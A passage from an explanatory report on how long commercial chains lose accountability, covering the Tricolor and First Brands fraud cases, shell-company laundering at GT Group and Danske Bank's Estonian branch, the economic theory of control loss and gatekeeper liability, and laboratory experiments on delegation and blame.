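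Double-pledging is hard for any single lender to notice. If Tricolor promises the same $10,000 car loan to a bank and to a bond trust, each can confirm that the car and the borrower exist. Only someone who compares the two lists can see the fraud. Such a comparison would not catch everything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that Tricolor also invented loans using fake vehicle identification numbers and reported loans as current when borrowers had stopped paying. Romero (2026), in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*, describes these claims and reports that one regular investor told the SEC it would never have accepted double-pledged loans. According to SEC figures in Pape (2026), *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*, bond investors are still owed about $945 million.

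Lenders questioned Tricolor's figures in mid-2025. In a secretly recorded call that August, its founder, Daniel Chu, allegedly worried that an auditor might ask to see the data on a screen and said "that would be a problem." If prosecutors are right, an auditor who looked directly at Tricolor's own system could have found what the company concealed in its monthly reports.

Three of Tricolor's executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating. The most recent to do so, former operating chief David Goodgame, told the judge in June 2026, "I knew that Tricolor was deceiving and defrauding the banks," according to Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*. His sentencing was set for 4 December, according to the industry newsletter Car Dealership Guy. Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set to start on 19 October, according to Bloomberg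 Law's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026). In August a judge refused to dismiss the lead charge, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. On 24 September Chu was still trying to exclude evidence from searches of his communications, according to Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*.

First Brands, an Ohio maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy with $12 million in the bank and more than $9 billion in liabilities. It raised cash by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies. In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the company inflated some invoices, invented others and sold some more than once. Prosecutors also allege that its founder, Patrick James, owned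 shell companies that borrowed against parts First Brands had already pledged to its main lenders, and that he routed the money to look like payments from customers. The main lenders regularly asked for First Brands' accounts, but these did not include the shell companies' debts.

James and his brother Edward pleaded not guilty in February 2026, and the judge set their trial for 13 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026). In late July the company's new chief executive described the alleged fraud in bankruptcy court (Wells, *NEW FIRST BRANDS CEO DETAILS ALLEGED FRAUD IN BANKRUPTCY COURT*, 2026). One executive, Peter Brumbergs, had pleaded guilty in January, and a second had confessed by June, according to Parlato's *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (2026). Parlato asks whether James directed the fraud or merely owned the company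 where it happened.

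## Case reports of money moved through shell companies

Prosecutors say the founder of First Brands used shell companies to disguise where money came from. Money launderers, who make the proceeds of crime look legitimate, do the same on a larger scale. In a practice called layering, they link several companies across borders, so that anyone tracing the money has to start again in each country.

### How layering works

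In an invented case, a customs official agrees to take a $1 million bribe from an importer. The official pays a formation agent, a firm that registers companies for other people, to set up a partnership in Britain. The agent supplies a nominee, someone who signs as director or partner for a fee and has no say in the business.

The partnership also needs owners on paper, so the agent lists two Belize companies that the agent owns, then writes a private power of attorney giving the official full control. *Inside scandal-rocked Danske Estonia and the shell-company ‘factories’ that served it*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes agencies that usually work this way. In return, the real owner often agrees to protect the agency from legal claims.

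The partnership opens a bank account in Estonia, and the importer signs a contract to buy $1 million of machine parts from it. The parts don't exist, but the bank has an invoice that matches the payment. A day later the partnership pays a Hong Kong company with an account in Latvia for the same parts. That company lends the money to another, which buys a flat in London where the official can live. The official hasn't signed any of the contracts used to justify these payments.

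A detective who starts from the importer's payment can search the British register and will find the nominee and the two Belize companies. To learn who owns those companies, the detective must ask the authorities in Belize, who will name the agent. The power of attorney may be kept in yet another country. The Estonian bank will also need a formal request, and its records lead only to the Hong Kong company, where the detective must start the search again.

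Adding another company takes a launderer far less time and money than tracing it takes a detective. One agency in ICIJ's investigation advertised British shell companies for less than $330, with some types ready in three days. If the detective's request to a foreign country takes six months, one such company can delay the investigation by that long.

The liquidators of International Trading Group, a failed British firm, pursued a claim of about $957,000 that led them to Premio Partners, a New Zealand shell company. In July 2010, a court in Auckland appointed separate liquidators for Premio. Premio had nominee directors from Russia and Vanuatu, and the money had gone through Latvian bank accounts, according to Naked Capitalism's *New Zealand’s Rogue Incorporator Ian Taylor Sighted in Malaysia and UK* (2012).

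The banks that handle the money see little more than the detective does. A bank learns who paid its customer and whom the customer paid, but not necessarily where the money started or ended up, according to the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). Even a bank that follows every rule can rarely establish that the money came from a crime.

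### GT Group

In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane at Bangkok airport. The manifest listed oil-drilling equipment, but the plane was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran in breach of a UN embargo. A New Zealand company, SP Trading, had hired the plane. The company's only director, Lu Zhang, was a 28-year-old cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A formation agent called GT Group paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she apparently knew nothing about the weapons, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*.

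A report published by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, traces who directed and owned SP Trading. Zhang also directed 78 other New Zealand companies. SP Trading's shares belonged to a company called VicAm, whose director, Nesita Manceau, had an address in Vanuatu and directed 280 other companies. VicAm's shares belonged to GT Group, the firm that had created SP Trading. The customer who wanted the plane appeared nowhere in this chain of ownership. When Findley and colleagues wrote their book, the people behind the shipment were still unknown.

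Zhang pleaded guilty to 74 counts of giving a false address. A High Court judge refused to discharge her without a conviction, interest.co.nz reported, but she received no further penalty. The rest of GT Group's business was legal. New Zealand required a company to name one director, who could be a nominee, and let the real owners stay anonymous. An ICIJ profile of GT Group founder Geoffrey Taylor concluded that he had apparently helped clients set up thousands of entities without breaking the law.

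New Zealand forced the Taylor family's registration businesses to close in 2011 after a 16-month investigation, according to OCCRP's *Offshore Registration Business Halts Operations*. But Findley and colleagues found the firm operating under another name. Foreign authorities kept writing to the New Zealand police about companies the Taylors had set up, and the police had received more than 350 inquiries by 2018.

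In April 2026, more than 16 years after the flight, Australian police arrested Taylor's son Ian in Queensland. The United States wants to try him on three money-laundering charges, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. No country had charged him before, according to interest.co.nz's *Expatriate New Zealander Ian Taylor arrested on the Gold Coast*. He has said that he was not responsible for what clients did with their companies and did not know about it. Comsure's *U.S. Always Gets Its Man* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 2,500 and reports that a court had scheduled his extradition hearing for August.

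### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank. Over the next nine years, about €200 billion flowed through the accounts of about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia. The Estonian branch held about 0.5 percent of the group's assets but earned 10.7 percent of its pre-tax profit in 2011. By 2013, almost all of the branch's profit before credit losses came from these foreign customers.

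Many of the customers were British partnerships with no visible business. British registration looked respectable, and although many of these partnerships had to file accounts, nobody checked the filings. Estonian police files obtained by ICIJ indicate that bankers at the branch secretly ran their own company-formation business, Beta Consult. The last digit of each invoice number identified the banker who made the sale. The law required these bankers to find out who owned each customer, but they were selling companies designed to hide their owners. One former account manager said his bonus depended only on how many transactions his customers made.

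An early warning came in June 2007, when Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish financial supervisor (the Danish FSA) that customers of the Estonian bank were making doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly". The Danish FSA asked Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, and both replied that there was no problem. Estonia's supervisor told the Danish authorities about its own findings in 2007 and four more times by 2014, according to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*.

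Danske's headquarters could not easily check on its Estonian branch. In 2008 it had abandoned a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because of the cost, and many customer files were in Estonian or Russian.

Howard Wilkinson, who ran a small trading team at the branch, discovered the problem when a colleague asked him to help look up a British partnership, Lantana Trade. The partnership had declared itself dormant in its public accounts, although large sums were passing through its bank account in Tallinn. In December 2013, after it had filed a second set of false accounts, Wilkinson reported it to headquarters in an email headed "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch".

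Auditors from headquarters visited in February 2014. An employee told three of them that the branch had not identified the real owners because doing so could cause trouble for the clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. The chief executive, Thomas Borgen, suggested considering a controlled wind-down. But two members of the executive board later cancelled an outside inquiry into Wilkinson's allegations, and the last accounts did not close until early 2016.

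Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to defrauding American banks, not to money laundering. It had misrepresented its controls so that the banks would handle its dollar payments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay More Than $2 Billion* (2022). Of the more than $2 billion it agreed to pay, about $1.2 billion went to the United States in criminal forfeiture and $672 million to Denmark, according to Palma and Milne's *Danske Bank to pay $2bn penalty for defrauding US banks* (2022). Like Zhang, Danske was convicted for false statements rather than for what the shell companies had done.

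Danske Bank's probation ended on 13 December 2025, according to BB.LV's *Free with a Clear Conscience* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Former Danske Bank CEO Cleared in $322M Investor Lawsuit* (2022) reports that Borgen, the bank's former chief executive, defeated a claim by 155 investors for 2.4 billion Danish crowns. He will not face a criminal trial, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *No Danske executives to be prosecuted*. Danske reported eight former employees of the branch to the Estonian police.

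### Concealment on purpose

In a laundering chain, the customer pays for information to be hidden, whereas in the garment and mortgage chains it was mostly lost because nobody had a good enough reason to pass it on. The power of attorney records exactly who controls the company, and it exists from the start, but only the agent and the owner have it. The person at the top knows which contracts are fake and where the money is, but the police, the tax office and the victims don't.

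As at Odebrecht, better reporting up the chain would therefore change nothing. Someone has to force disclosure to the people the owner would rather not inform.

Intermediaries often don't know what the shell companies are doing, and some prefer not to know. Martin Woods, a former compliance officer at Wachovia, said, "Knowledge is contamination." Dmitrijs Krasko, a formation agent who signed the accounts of hundreds of British partnerships, told ICIJ's reporting partner that he could not be completely sure what such a company was doing.

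Danske's headquarters had lost track of what its branch was doing partly because it wanted to save money on computers, and an honest company might lose track of a supplier for the same reason. The branch's customers benefited from that ignorance without having to arrange it, so deliberate concealment is easier when the intermediaries are already careless.

Of the four questions, the first, which party acted, is the hardest for outsiders to answer about these chains. Searching the register often turns up a name that is no help. The signature of Ali Moulaye, a dentist in Belgium, appears on the accounts of 385 British partnerships. Nine of them received $4.1 billion while declaring less than $500,000 in revenue. Moulaye says that he knows nothing about it and that anyone could forge his signature. Another 36 companies with accounts at the branch listed their address as a house in Leicester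 where a cleaner lived with her children.

The real owners plainly knew what was happening, so the second question matters mainly for the gatekeepers, who could have found out a lot. Wilkinson needed only a quick search of a public register. Deutsche Bank's automated system flagged one British partnership, Ergoinvest, 12 times in about 18 months, and each time the staff decided not to report it.

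Courts mostly reached parties who had a fixed address, like Zhang in Auckland, or who needed access to dollars, like Danske, which depended on American banks. Prosecuting the owners for laundering is harder, because prosecutors have to prove that the money came from a crime, and the evidence may be in other countries.

A shell company is judgment-proof almost by design, since it may hold money for only a few hours. Danske had the money to pay a judgment, and other banks could stop its Estonian branch by refusing to handle the branch's dollar payments. One bank did so in 2013, but another apparently agreed to take on the business. In 2015 Deutsche Bank and Bank of America both withdrew, leaving the branch without access to dollars, and Danske closed the division by the end of the year. Estonia's supervisor had also ordered changes, so the closure can't be credited to the banks alone. Still,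 the two episodes suggest that a gatekeeper's refusal is much more effective when the customer has no alternative.

### What leaks and prosecutions miss

The $230 billion that journalists have given as the size of the Danske laundering scandal is the dollar equivalent of everything that flowed through the accounts. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of it to be suspicious but did not estimate how much. By 2020 the Estonian authorities were investigating up to $2 billion in suspected laundering, less than 1 percent of the total. The true amount could be far higher, but nobody has proved that it is.

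The law firm was also investigating a client, Danske, that it advised on other matters. It did not describe its inquiry as impartial, and it found that the board, its chairman and Borgen had not breached their legal duties to the bank. Its findings about the branch are easier to trust because they were so damaging to Danske.

Leaked files have a different bias. ICIJ found 3,267 British partnerships in the FinCEN Files, a collection of banks' reports to the US Treasury about suspicious payments. Four agencies had created more than half of these partnerships. But congressional investigators had requested some of the reports while investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the collection probably contains more Russian and Baltic business than a random sample would. The reports also record banks' suspicions, which may be wrong.

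Schemes that nobody suspects don't produce case reports, and they may look quite different. Investigators had examined roughly 6,200 Danske customers by 2018. About 3,500 stood out mainly because they shared an address or other details with other suspicious customers, and another 1,700 because their public accounts didn't match their payments. A launderer who paid for a separate address and filed plausible accounts would have passed both tests, and the bank might still list them as an ordinary customer.

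## Economic and legal theory of why long chains lose control

Four explanations from economics and law fit the garment, mortgage and shell-company chains, and they lead to different remedies.

### A little lost at every link

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss limits how large a company can grow, because each extra layer of management carries out only part of what the layer above intends. If each link in a chain passes on a share *a* of an instruction, *n* links pass on *a* to the power *n*. At 90 percent per link, five links leave 59 percent of the instruction and ten leave 35 percent.

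The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made a parallel argument about government in *Implementation* (1973). They studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, which had wide support but produced few jobs in its first years. They counted 70 separate agreements that officials had to reach. If each has a 95 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 is below 3 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is slightly less than half.

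Both calculations treat the links as independent. If every link instead drops the same tenth of the instruction, because the same clause is expensive to obey, 90 percent remains after ten links rather than 35 percent. But if the missing tenth is the clause about fire exits, the workers get none of the protection that clause was meant to provide. Similarly, once a mortgage broker leaves out a borrower's lost job, the later links cannot lose that information because it is already gone.

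The calculations also assume that nobody corrects a mistake. An official who fails to get an agreement can ask again, and if each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of success, at least one of two will succeed 99 percent of the time. If a check at every link restores half of what that link lost, 60 percent of an instruction survives ten links. If the party at the top compares the finished work with its original instruction, the number of links hardly matters.

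The main objection to the model is that errors can be corrected, since long chains deliver millions of shirts on time. But while a buyer can count the shirts and check the delivery date, it can't tell from a shirt whether the factory's exits were locked. Control loss should therefore be worst for requirements that leave no trace in the product.

The remedy is to shorten the chain or add a channel that bypasses its links. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated organisations with 3 to 11 levels to compare dual hierarchies, mentoring, and stronger ties between managers and their direct subordinates. In some later models of supervision, extra levels don't weaken control if workers can't tell when someone is checking on them, which supports unannounced inspections.

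A company could also do the risky work itself. Short, Toffel and Hugill point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that economic theory predicts this when a supplier's conduct could badly damage the company's reputation. In practice, companies have kept outsourcing because it is cheaper, and have tried to limit the risk by monitoring their suppliers.

### Firms with too little to lose

A firm may understand an instruction and still have little reason to follow it. Suppose a chemical workshop has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a safety measure costing $50,000 a year would cut that to 1 percent. The measure prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But if the workshop has only $1 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the measure reduces the damages it can expect to pay from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. It would spend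 $50,000 to save $10,000, so it skips the measure.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this situation for firms that know their risks and weigh them against their own assets. The outcome depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, careful or not, so the workshop would need more than $5 million in assets for the measure to be worth its cost. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. The measure would therefore free the workshop from all liability, and $2.5 million in assets would be enough. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that Shavell's comparison of the two rules depends on treating care as effort. If care costs money, spending on it also reduces what victims can collect.

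A firm with few assets may also enter a business that does more harm than good. If the workshop earns $80,000 a year, it expects to keep $60,000 after paying damages. Yet precautions and expected harm would total $150,000 a year even with the safety measure.

This matters for chains because a rich company can hand the dangerous step to a poor one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, focusing on hazards that cause disease long after exposure. Because the claims arrive late, firms have many ways to avoid paying them. Their later chapter, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Rausser's summary of a project for the US National Science Foundation describes large firms moving hazardous processes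 into subsidiaries or buying from outside suppliers instead. These subsidiaries and suppliers typically have little capital and expect to go bankrupt if an accident happens.

However, small firms enter industries for many reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared unintended pollution releases across American states with different liability laws. It found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution had influenced each state's choice of law. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Liability can therefore reduce overall harm even if some firms are partly sheltered from it.

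Higher damages can deter a firm that usually escapes detection, but not one that already can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* therefore separates defendants who are hard to find from those who have no money. If a firm with $100 million has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, making it pay ten times the $10 million harm gives it a reason to be careful again. The same increase has no effect on a workshop with $1 million, which already can't cover the harm. Shell companies are often both hard to trace and without assets.

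One remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer covering the full $10 million would charge about $200,000 a year without the safety measure and $100,000 with it, so the workshop would save money by spending $50,000 on the measure. Few poor firms would buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that they would otherwise leave to the victims. But Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. The premium then stays the same whatever the firm does, so the workshop loses even its weak $10,000 incentive.

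A legislature could instead require firms to hold $10 million in assets. This would exclude some firms that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average but not for a disaster.

It could also make a richer party liable. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the poorer one does. Spier and Van Loo (2025) apply similar reasoning to online platforms, which can profit from bad actors and could use automated monitoring to stop them. A draft of their article, *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), says that one reason to hold platforms liable is that many of these bad actors are judgment-proof.

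### When only the combined result is visible

Even firms with plenty of money may be careless if they share the damages. Suppose five rich firms handle a dangerous cargo, and each can spend $50,000 to cut the chance of a $10 million disaster by one percentage point. Each measure prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so all five should take it. But if a court can't tell who was careless and divides the damages equally, spending the $50,000 reduces a firm's own expected damages by only $20,000, so all five skip the measure.

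Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed how general this problem is. He considered a team whose members choose their effort privately, so that pay can depend only on what they produce together. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes the key condition as *s*₁(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ(*x*) = *x*, where the members' payments add up to the value of the output, *x*. Each member bears the full burden of any extra effort but receives only part of the extra output. Giving everyone enough incentive would require giving each member all of the extra output, which is impossible if the shares must add up to 100 percent. As Rasmusen (1987) restates the theorem, no contract that divides all the output among the members can produce the efficient level of effort.

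Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the payments no longer have to add up to the output. In the cargo example, the state could make each firm pay the full $10 million after a disaster. It would collect $50 million, give the victims $10 million and keep the rest. Each firm would then save $100,000 by spending $50,000. A rule that lets victims collect the whole $10 million from any one firm doesn't have this effect, because the five together still pay only $10 million. But the outsider would profit from disasters by keeping the extra $40 million, so it may not try very hard to prevent them.

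The main objection to applying the theorem widely is that people can often measure more than one output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team can generally manage without an outsider if the number of separately measured outputs exceeds the number of choices its members make, divided by one less than the number of members. Five firms with one choice each would need more than 5/4 measures, so two would usually be enough.

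Measuring only the team's result is sometimes enough to hold each worker accountable. *The O-ring theory* describes teams in which one careless worker is sure to ruin the result. If the manager punishes everyone for a bad result, nobody can hide behind the others' efforts. This doesn't carry over well to factory safety, where luck decides whether carelessness causes harm. A factory can lock its exits for years without having a fire, so a good result doesn't prove that everyone was careful.

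Rana Plaza had the features of a joint production problem. Factories serving many brands depended on the same pillars, so any brand that paid for a structural survey would have protected the other brands' suppliers too. The brands could have split the cost, or someone could have made each of them responsible for the whole building. When the parties do different jobs, the usual remedy is to record and check each party's work separately.

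### Choosing not to know

If knowing about a danger makes a company liable for it, the company may prefer not to look. Suppose one factory in ten has a dangerous defect, and a defective factory has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 per factory. An inspection costs $10,000 and always finds the defect, and a repair costs $200,000, or $20,000 on average across all factories. A brand can therefore prevent $100,000 of expected harm per factory for $30,000.

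If the brand is liable only for defects it knew about, it saves the $30,000 by never inspecting. If it is liable for any harm, whether or not it knew about the defect, inspecting is much cheaper than waiting to be sued. The same is true if it is liable for whatever a reasonable inspection would have found, but a court then has to decide what counts as reasonable.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts how American courts created a similar incentive for early online services. In 1991 CompuServe won a defamation case partly because the court believed, wrongly, that the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court gave Prodigy the greater responsibility of a publisher because it did screen messages. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the next year. The Canadian judges in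 the Loblaw case also tied responsibility to how much a company had undertaken to check.

The main objection to the theory is that ignorance has costs too. In *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019) model a buyer that loses money whenever journalists, regulators or campaigners expose a violation at one of its suppliers. The buyer can audit suppliers to avoid this, but if one fails, it must pay to fix the problem or drop the supplier. Ignorance is therefore most attractive when exposure is unlikely, as it may be for a workshop that nobody has connected to the brand.

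### Audits that encourage hiding

Suppliers can also hide problems from the party at the top of the chain. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer’s Audit*, modelled a supplier that can spend money on preventing harm or on concealing problems from the auditor. More auditing makes both more attractive, but the better the supplier hides its problems, the less it gains by fixing them.

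In an invented example, a supplier earns $100,000 from an order unless it fails an audit. Its factory is unsafe, and auditors will discover this if the supplier does nothing. For $10,000, it can get a 50 percent chance of making the factory safe. For $30,000, it can hide the problems and have a 90 percent chance that auditors miss them. The table shows the supplier's expected earnings.

| | 30% chance of audit, $100,000 order | 80% chance of audit, $100,000 order | 80% chance of audit, $50,000 order |
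|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $70,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Spend on safety | **$75,000** | $50,000 | **$20,000** |
| Hide the problems | $67,000 | **$62,000** | $16,000 |

When the buyer raises the chance of an audit from 30 to 80 percent, the supplier stops spending on safety and starts hiding problems from the auditor. Doing both would earn it less in every case. If the buyer then halves what the supplier earns from the order, the supplier returns to safety because it has less to protect by hiding. Plambeck and Taylor found the same surprising effect in their model, where squeezing a supplier's margin can make it more careful. Publishing bad audit reports, lending suppliers money, or fining them for harm or deception can make them less careful.

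These results hold only under what Plambeck and Taylor call the "backfiring condition", which is met if the supplier is likely to succeed in hiding information from the auditor. Their evidence that the condition is common is anecdotal. Squeezing margins also works only if the supplier can still afford safety, and Bangladeshi subcontractors often have very little money to spare.

The safer remedy is to make hiding more expensive. If hiding cost $50,000 in the example, the supplier facing frequent audits would earn $42,000 by hiding and $50,000 by spending on safety. Newswise, summarizing an earlier version of the research, reports that Taylor suggested hotlines on which workers could report hazards. Suppliers can hide cheaply by coaching employees and using software that produces two sets of records, and a hotline counters both. Taylor also suggested penalties for suppliers, but the published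 paper warns that these can backfire too.

A buyer can also do without inspections. *Competition or Compensation* (Taylor and Wiggins, 1997) describes an "American" system, in which suppliers bid for each contract and buyers inspect large orders, and a "Japanese" one, in which a supplier earns a premium through small repeat orders without inspections. The premium gives the supplier something to lose if its quality slips. Plambeck and Taylor's advice to cut margins differs because Taylor and Wiggins were concerned with defects in the goods themselves, such as crooked seams, which a buyer will eventually notice. The buyer may never notice a locked exit, so a premium alone gives the supplier no reason to unlock it.

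### Making gatekeepers liable

If the wrongdoer can't pay and the party at the top can't or won't check what happens below it, the law can penalize gatekeepers who don't withhold their help from wrongdoers. Kraakman (1986) examined this approach, called gatekeeper liability, in *Gatekeepers*.

Kraakman thought this justified only under four conditions, which Zittrain quotes. One is that the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it. A judgment-proof shell company easily meets this condition.

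Gatekeepers must also lack enough reason of their own to act. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that contracts often give certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately, because buyers rely on their judgment. The argument is less convincing when the seller chooses and pays the certifier, as the banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds.

Kraakman's third condition is that gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Formation agents probably fail this condition, because a client can go to another agent, perhaps in another country, if the first refuses. Banks that handle dollar payments come closer to meeting it, because a customer like Danske's Estonian branch can run out of alternatives.

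Finally, the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, which depends on the gatekeeper's job. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test, and chaperones, who monitor a client over a long relationship. A bank can act as a bouncer by checking a name against a list, but it would have to be a chaperone to find out whether an invoice for machine parts was real. Kraakman also counted harm to innocent people as a cost, such as when an honest business loses its account because its bank is afraid of being sued.

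Gatekeepers can choose ignorance too. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal to counter this "head-in-the-sand" approach by requiring them to act on weaker suspicions and report to one designated regulator. They would then have to speak up early in a deal, before loyalty to the client made it harder. But a low threshold could overwhelm the regulator with reports about innocent clients.

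The law often protects gatekeepers from lawsuits by the companies that hired them. Shapira (2024) criticizes the American doctrine of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault") in *Compliance Gatekeepers*. The doctrine can stop a company that took part in wrongdoing from suing its advisers for negligence. Shapira wants courts to narrow the doctrine and to let shareholders see documents about the gatekeepers' work.

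Adding gatekeepers doesn't necessarily help. *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out that earlier theory overlooked that lawyers, bankers and accountants work on the same deal and depend on one another. If a court can tell only that a fraud got past all of them, and divides the damages among them, each has too little reason to check, like the five firms with the dangerous cargo.

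## Laboratory experiments on people who delegate

In economic theory, a company avoids knowledge or hands risky work to others because this protects it from paying damages. Players in a laboratory experiment can't sue each other, yet they still delegate unpleasant decisions and avoid learning whom they hurt. Experimenters often study this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Many of the players who divide the money share some of it, although they would earn more by keeping it all.

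### Hiring someone less generous

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

The players did not have to ask their agents to be selfish. If one agent gives the recipient $2 out of $10 and another gives nothing, a player who hires the second agent next time keeps $2 more. Similarly, a clothing brand doesn't have to ask suppliers to save money on fire doors if it moves its orders to the cheapest one each season. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe how the player who hires feels less responsible in such an arrangement, while the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

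### Declining free information

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered players a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, players knew that taking the $5 would give the recipient $4 more, and 74 percent took it, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. In another version, players did not know whether the $6 option would hurt the recipient, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Many did not click, and fair choices became less common.

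Purely selfish players can't explain the drop, because they would have taken the $6 in the basic version too. It must come from people who would give up a dollar if they knew it helped, but who preferred not to find out. They avoided only their own discomfort, whereas a brand that skips a $10,000 inspection saves the money and may avoid a lawsuit.

In a third version, two players chose at the same time, and the selfish outcome occurred only if both chose it. Either could have prevented it, so neither could truthfully say that their choice made no difference. But Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains that nobody could single out one of them for blame. Selfish choices became more common here too.

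Players might have avoided the button because they worried about what the experimenters would think of them. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the test with a double-blind procedure, so that the experimenters couldn't link choices to people, and confirmed the result.

### Who gets the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether delegating protects people from punishment. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give the second player 9, and leave the two recipients 1 each. In some versions, the first player could also hand the decision to the second player, who had to make it and gained just as much from the unfair split. One recipient, chosen at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

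The table shows how many points recipients took away, on average, after an unfair outcome. The first two rows come from the main version, with 144 students.

| Who or what made the unfair choice | Taken from first player | Taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first player left the decision to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

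First players also kept the most points by delegating. After punishment, those who chose the unfair split themselves kept 4.73 points on average, those who chose the fair split kept 4.80, and those who delegated kept 5.93. Second players chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time and took most of the punishment for it. When recipients could punish, 56 percent of first players delegated, compared with 17 percent when recipients could not.

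To test whether recipients would see through this with practice, Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 other students play ten rounds. The recipients did not become harsher toward first players who delegated. First players delegated in 53 percent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, the probability of an unfair split was about 39 percent at the start, because 17 percent of first players chose it themselves and 56 percent delegated to someone with a 40 percent chance of choosing it. Delegating therefore raised the probability only from 39 to 40 percent, and the second player's unfair choice raised it from 40 to 100. By this measure, the first player bears about 2 percent of the responsibility. Recipients aimed a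 larger share of their punishment at the first player, about a quarter, but the measure still explained their behaviour better than theories based on unequal outcomes or on intentions.

If second players had always chosen the unfair split, a first player who delegated would bear all the responsibility under the same measure. Likewise, the more certain a subcontractor is to cut corners, the more blame should fall on whoever hired it.

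Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a smaller effect when people could punish only the player at the top. This player had $10 to split with a recipient, but could instead sell a go-between the right to split it, at any price up to $10. A fourth player then decided how much to take away from the first. On average, players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22, while those who sold the right for $10, which also left the recipient with nothing, lost $4.30.

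That is an 18 percent reduction, compared with 69 percent in Zurich, where the second player had a real choice and recipients could punish that player instead. Coffman's 64 participants each played all four roles, and those who sold the right were also more lenient toward others who did. The effect reappeared at the highest stakes in a 24-person session that avoided the language of buying and selling. It was not clear in another variant, where the first player could let a third party take money.

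In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce a decision that someone else had made. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more for an unfair decision than when the decision maker announced it, apparently because of how the spokespersons delivered the news. Delegating only the announcement did not protect these decision makers the way delegating the decision itself had protected first players in Zurich.

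The people who punished in Zurich and in Coffman's experiment knew exactly who had delegated and who had gained, unlike the families of the Tazreen workers, who had to learn from burned labels which brands were involved. The experiments suggest that blame can shift down a chain even when nobody hides anything, and that better records alone may not return it to the top.

### People who pass on an order

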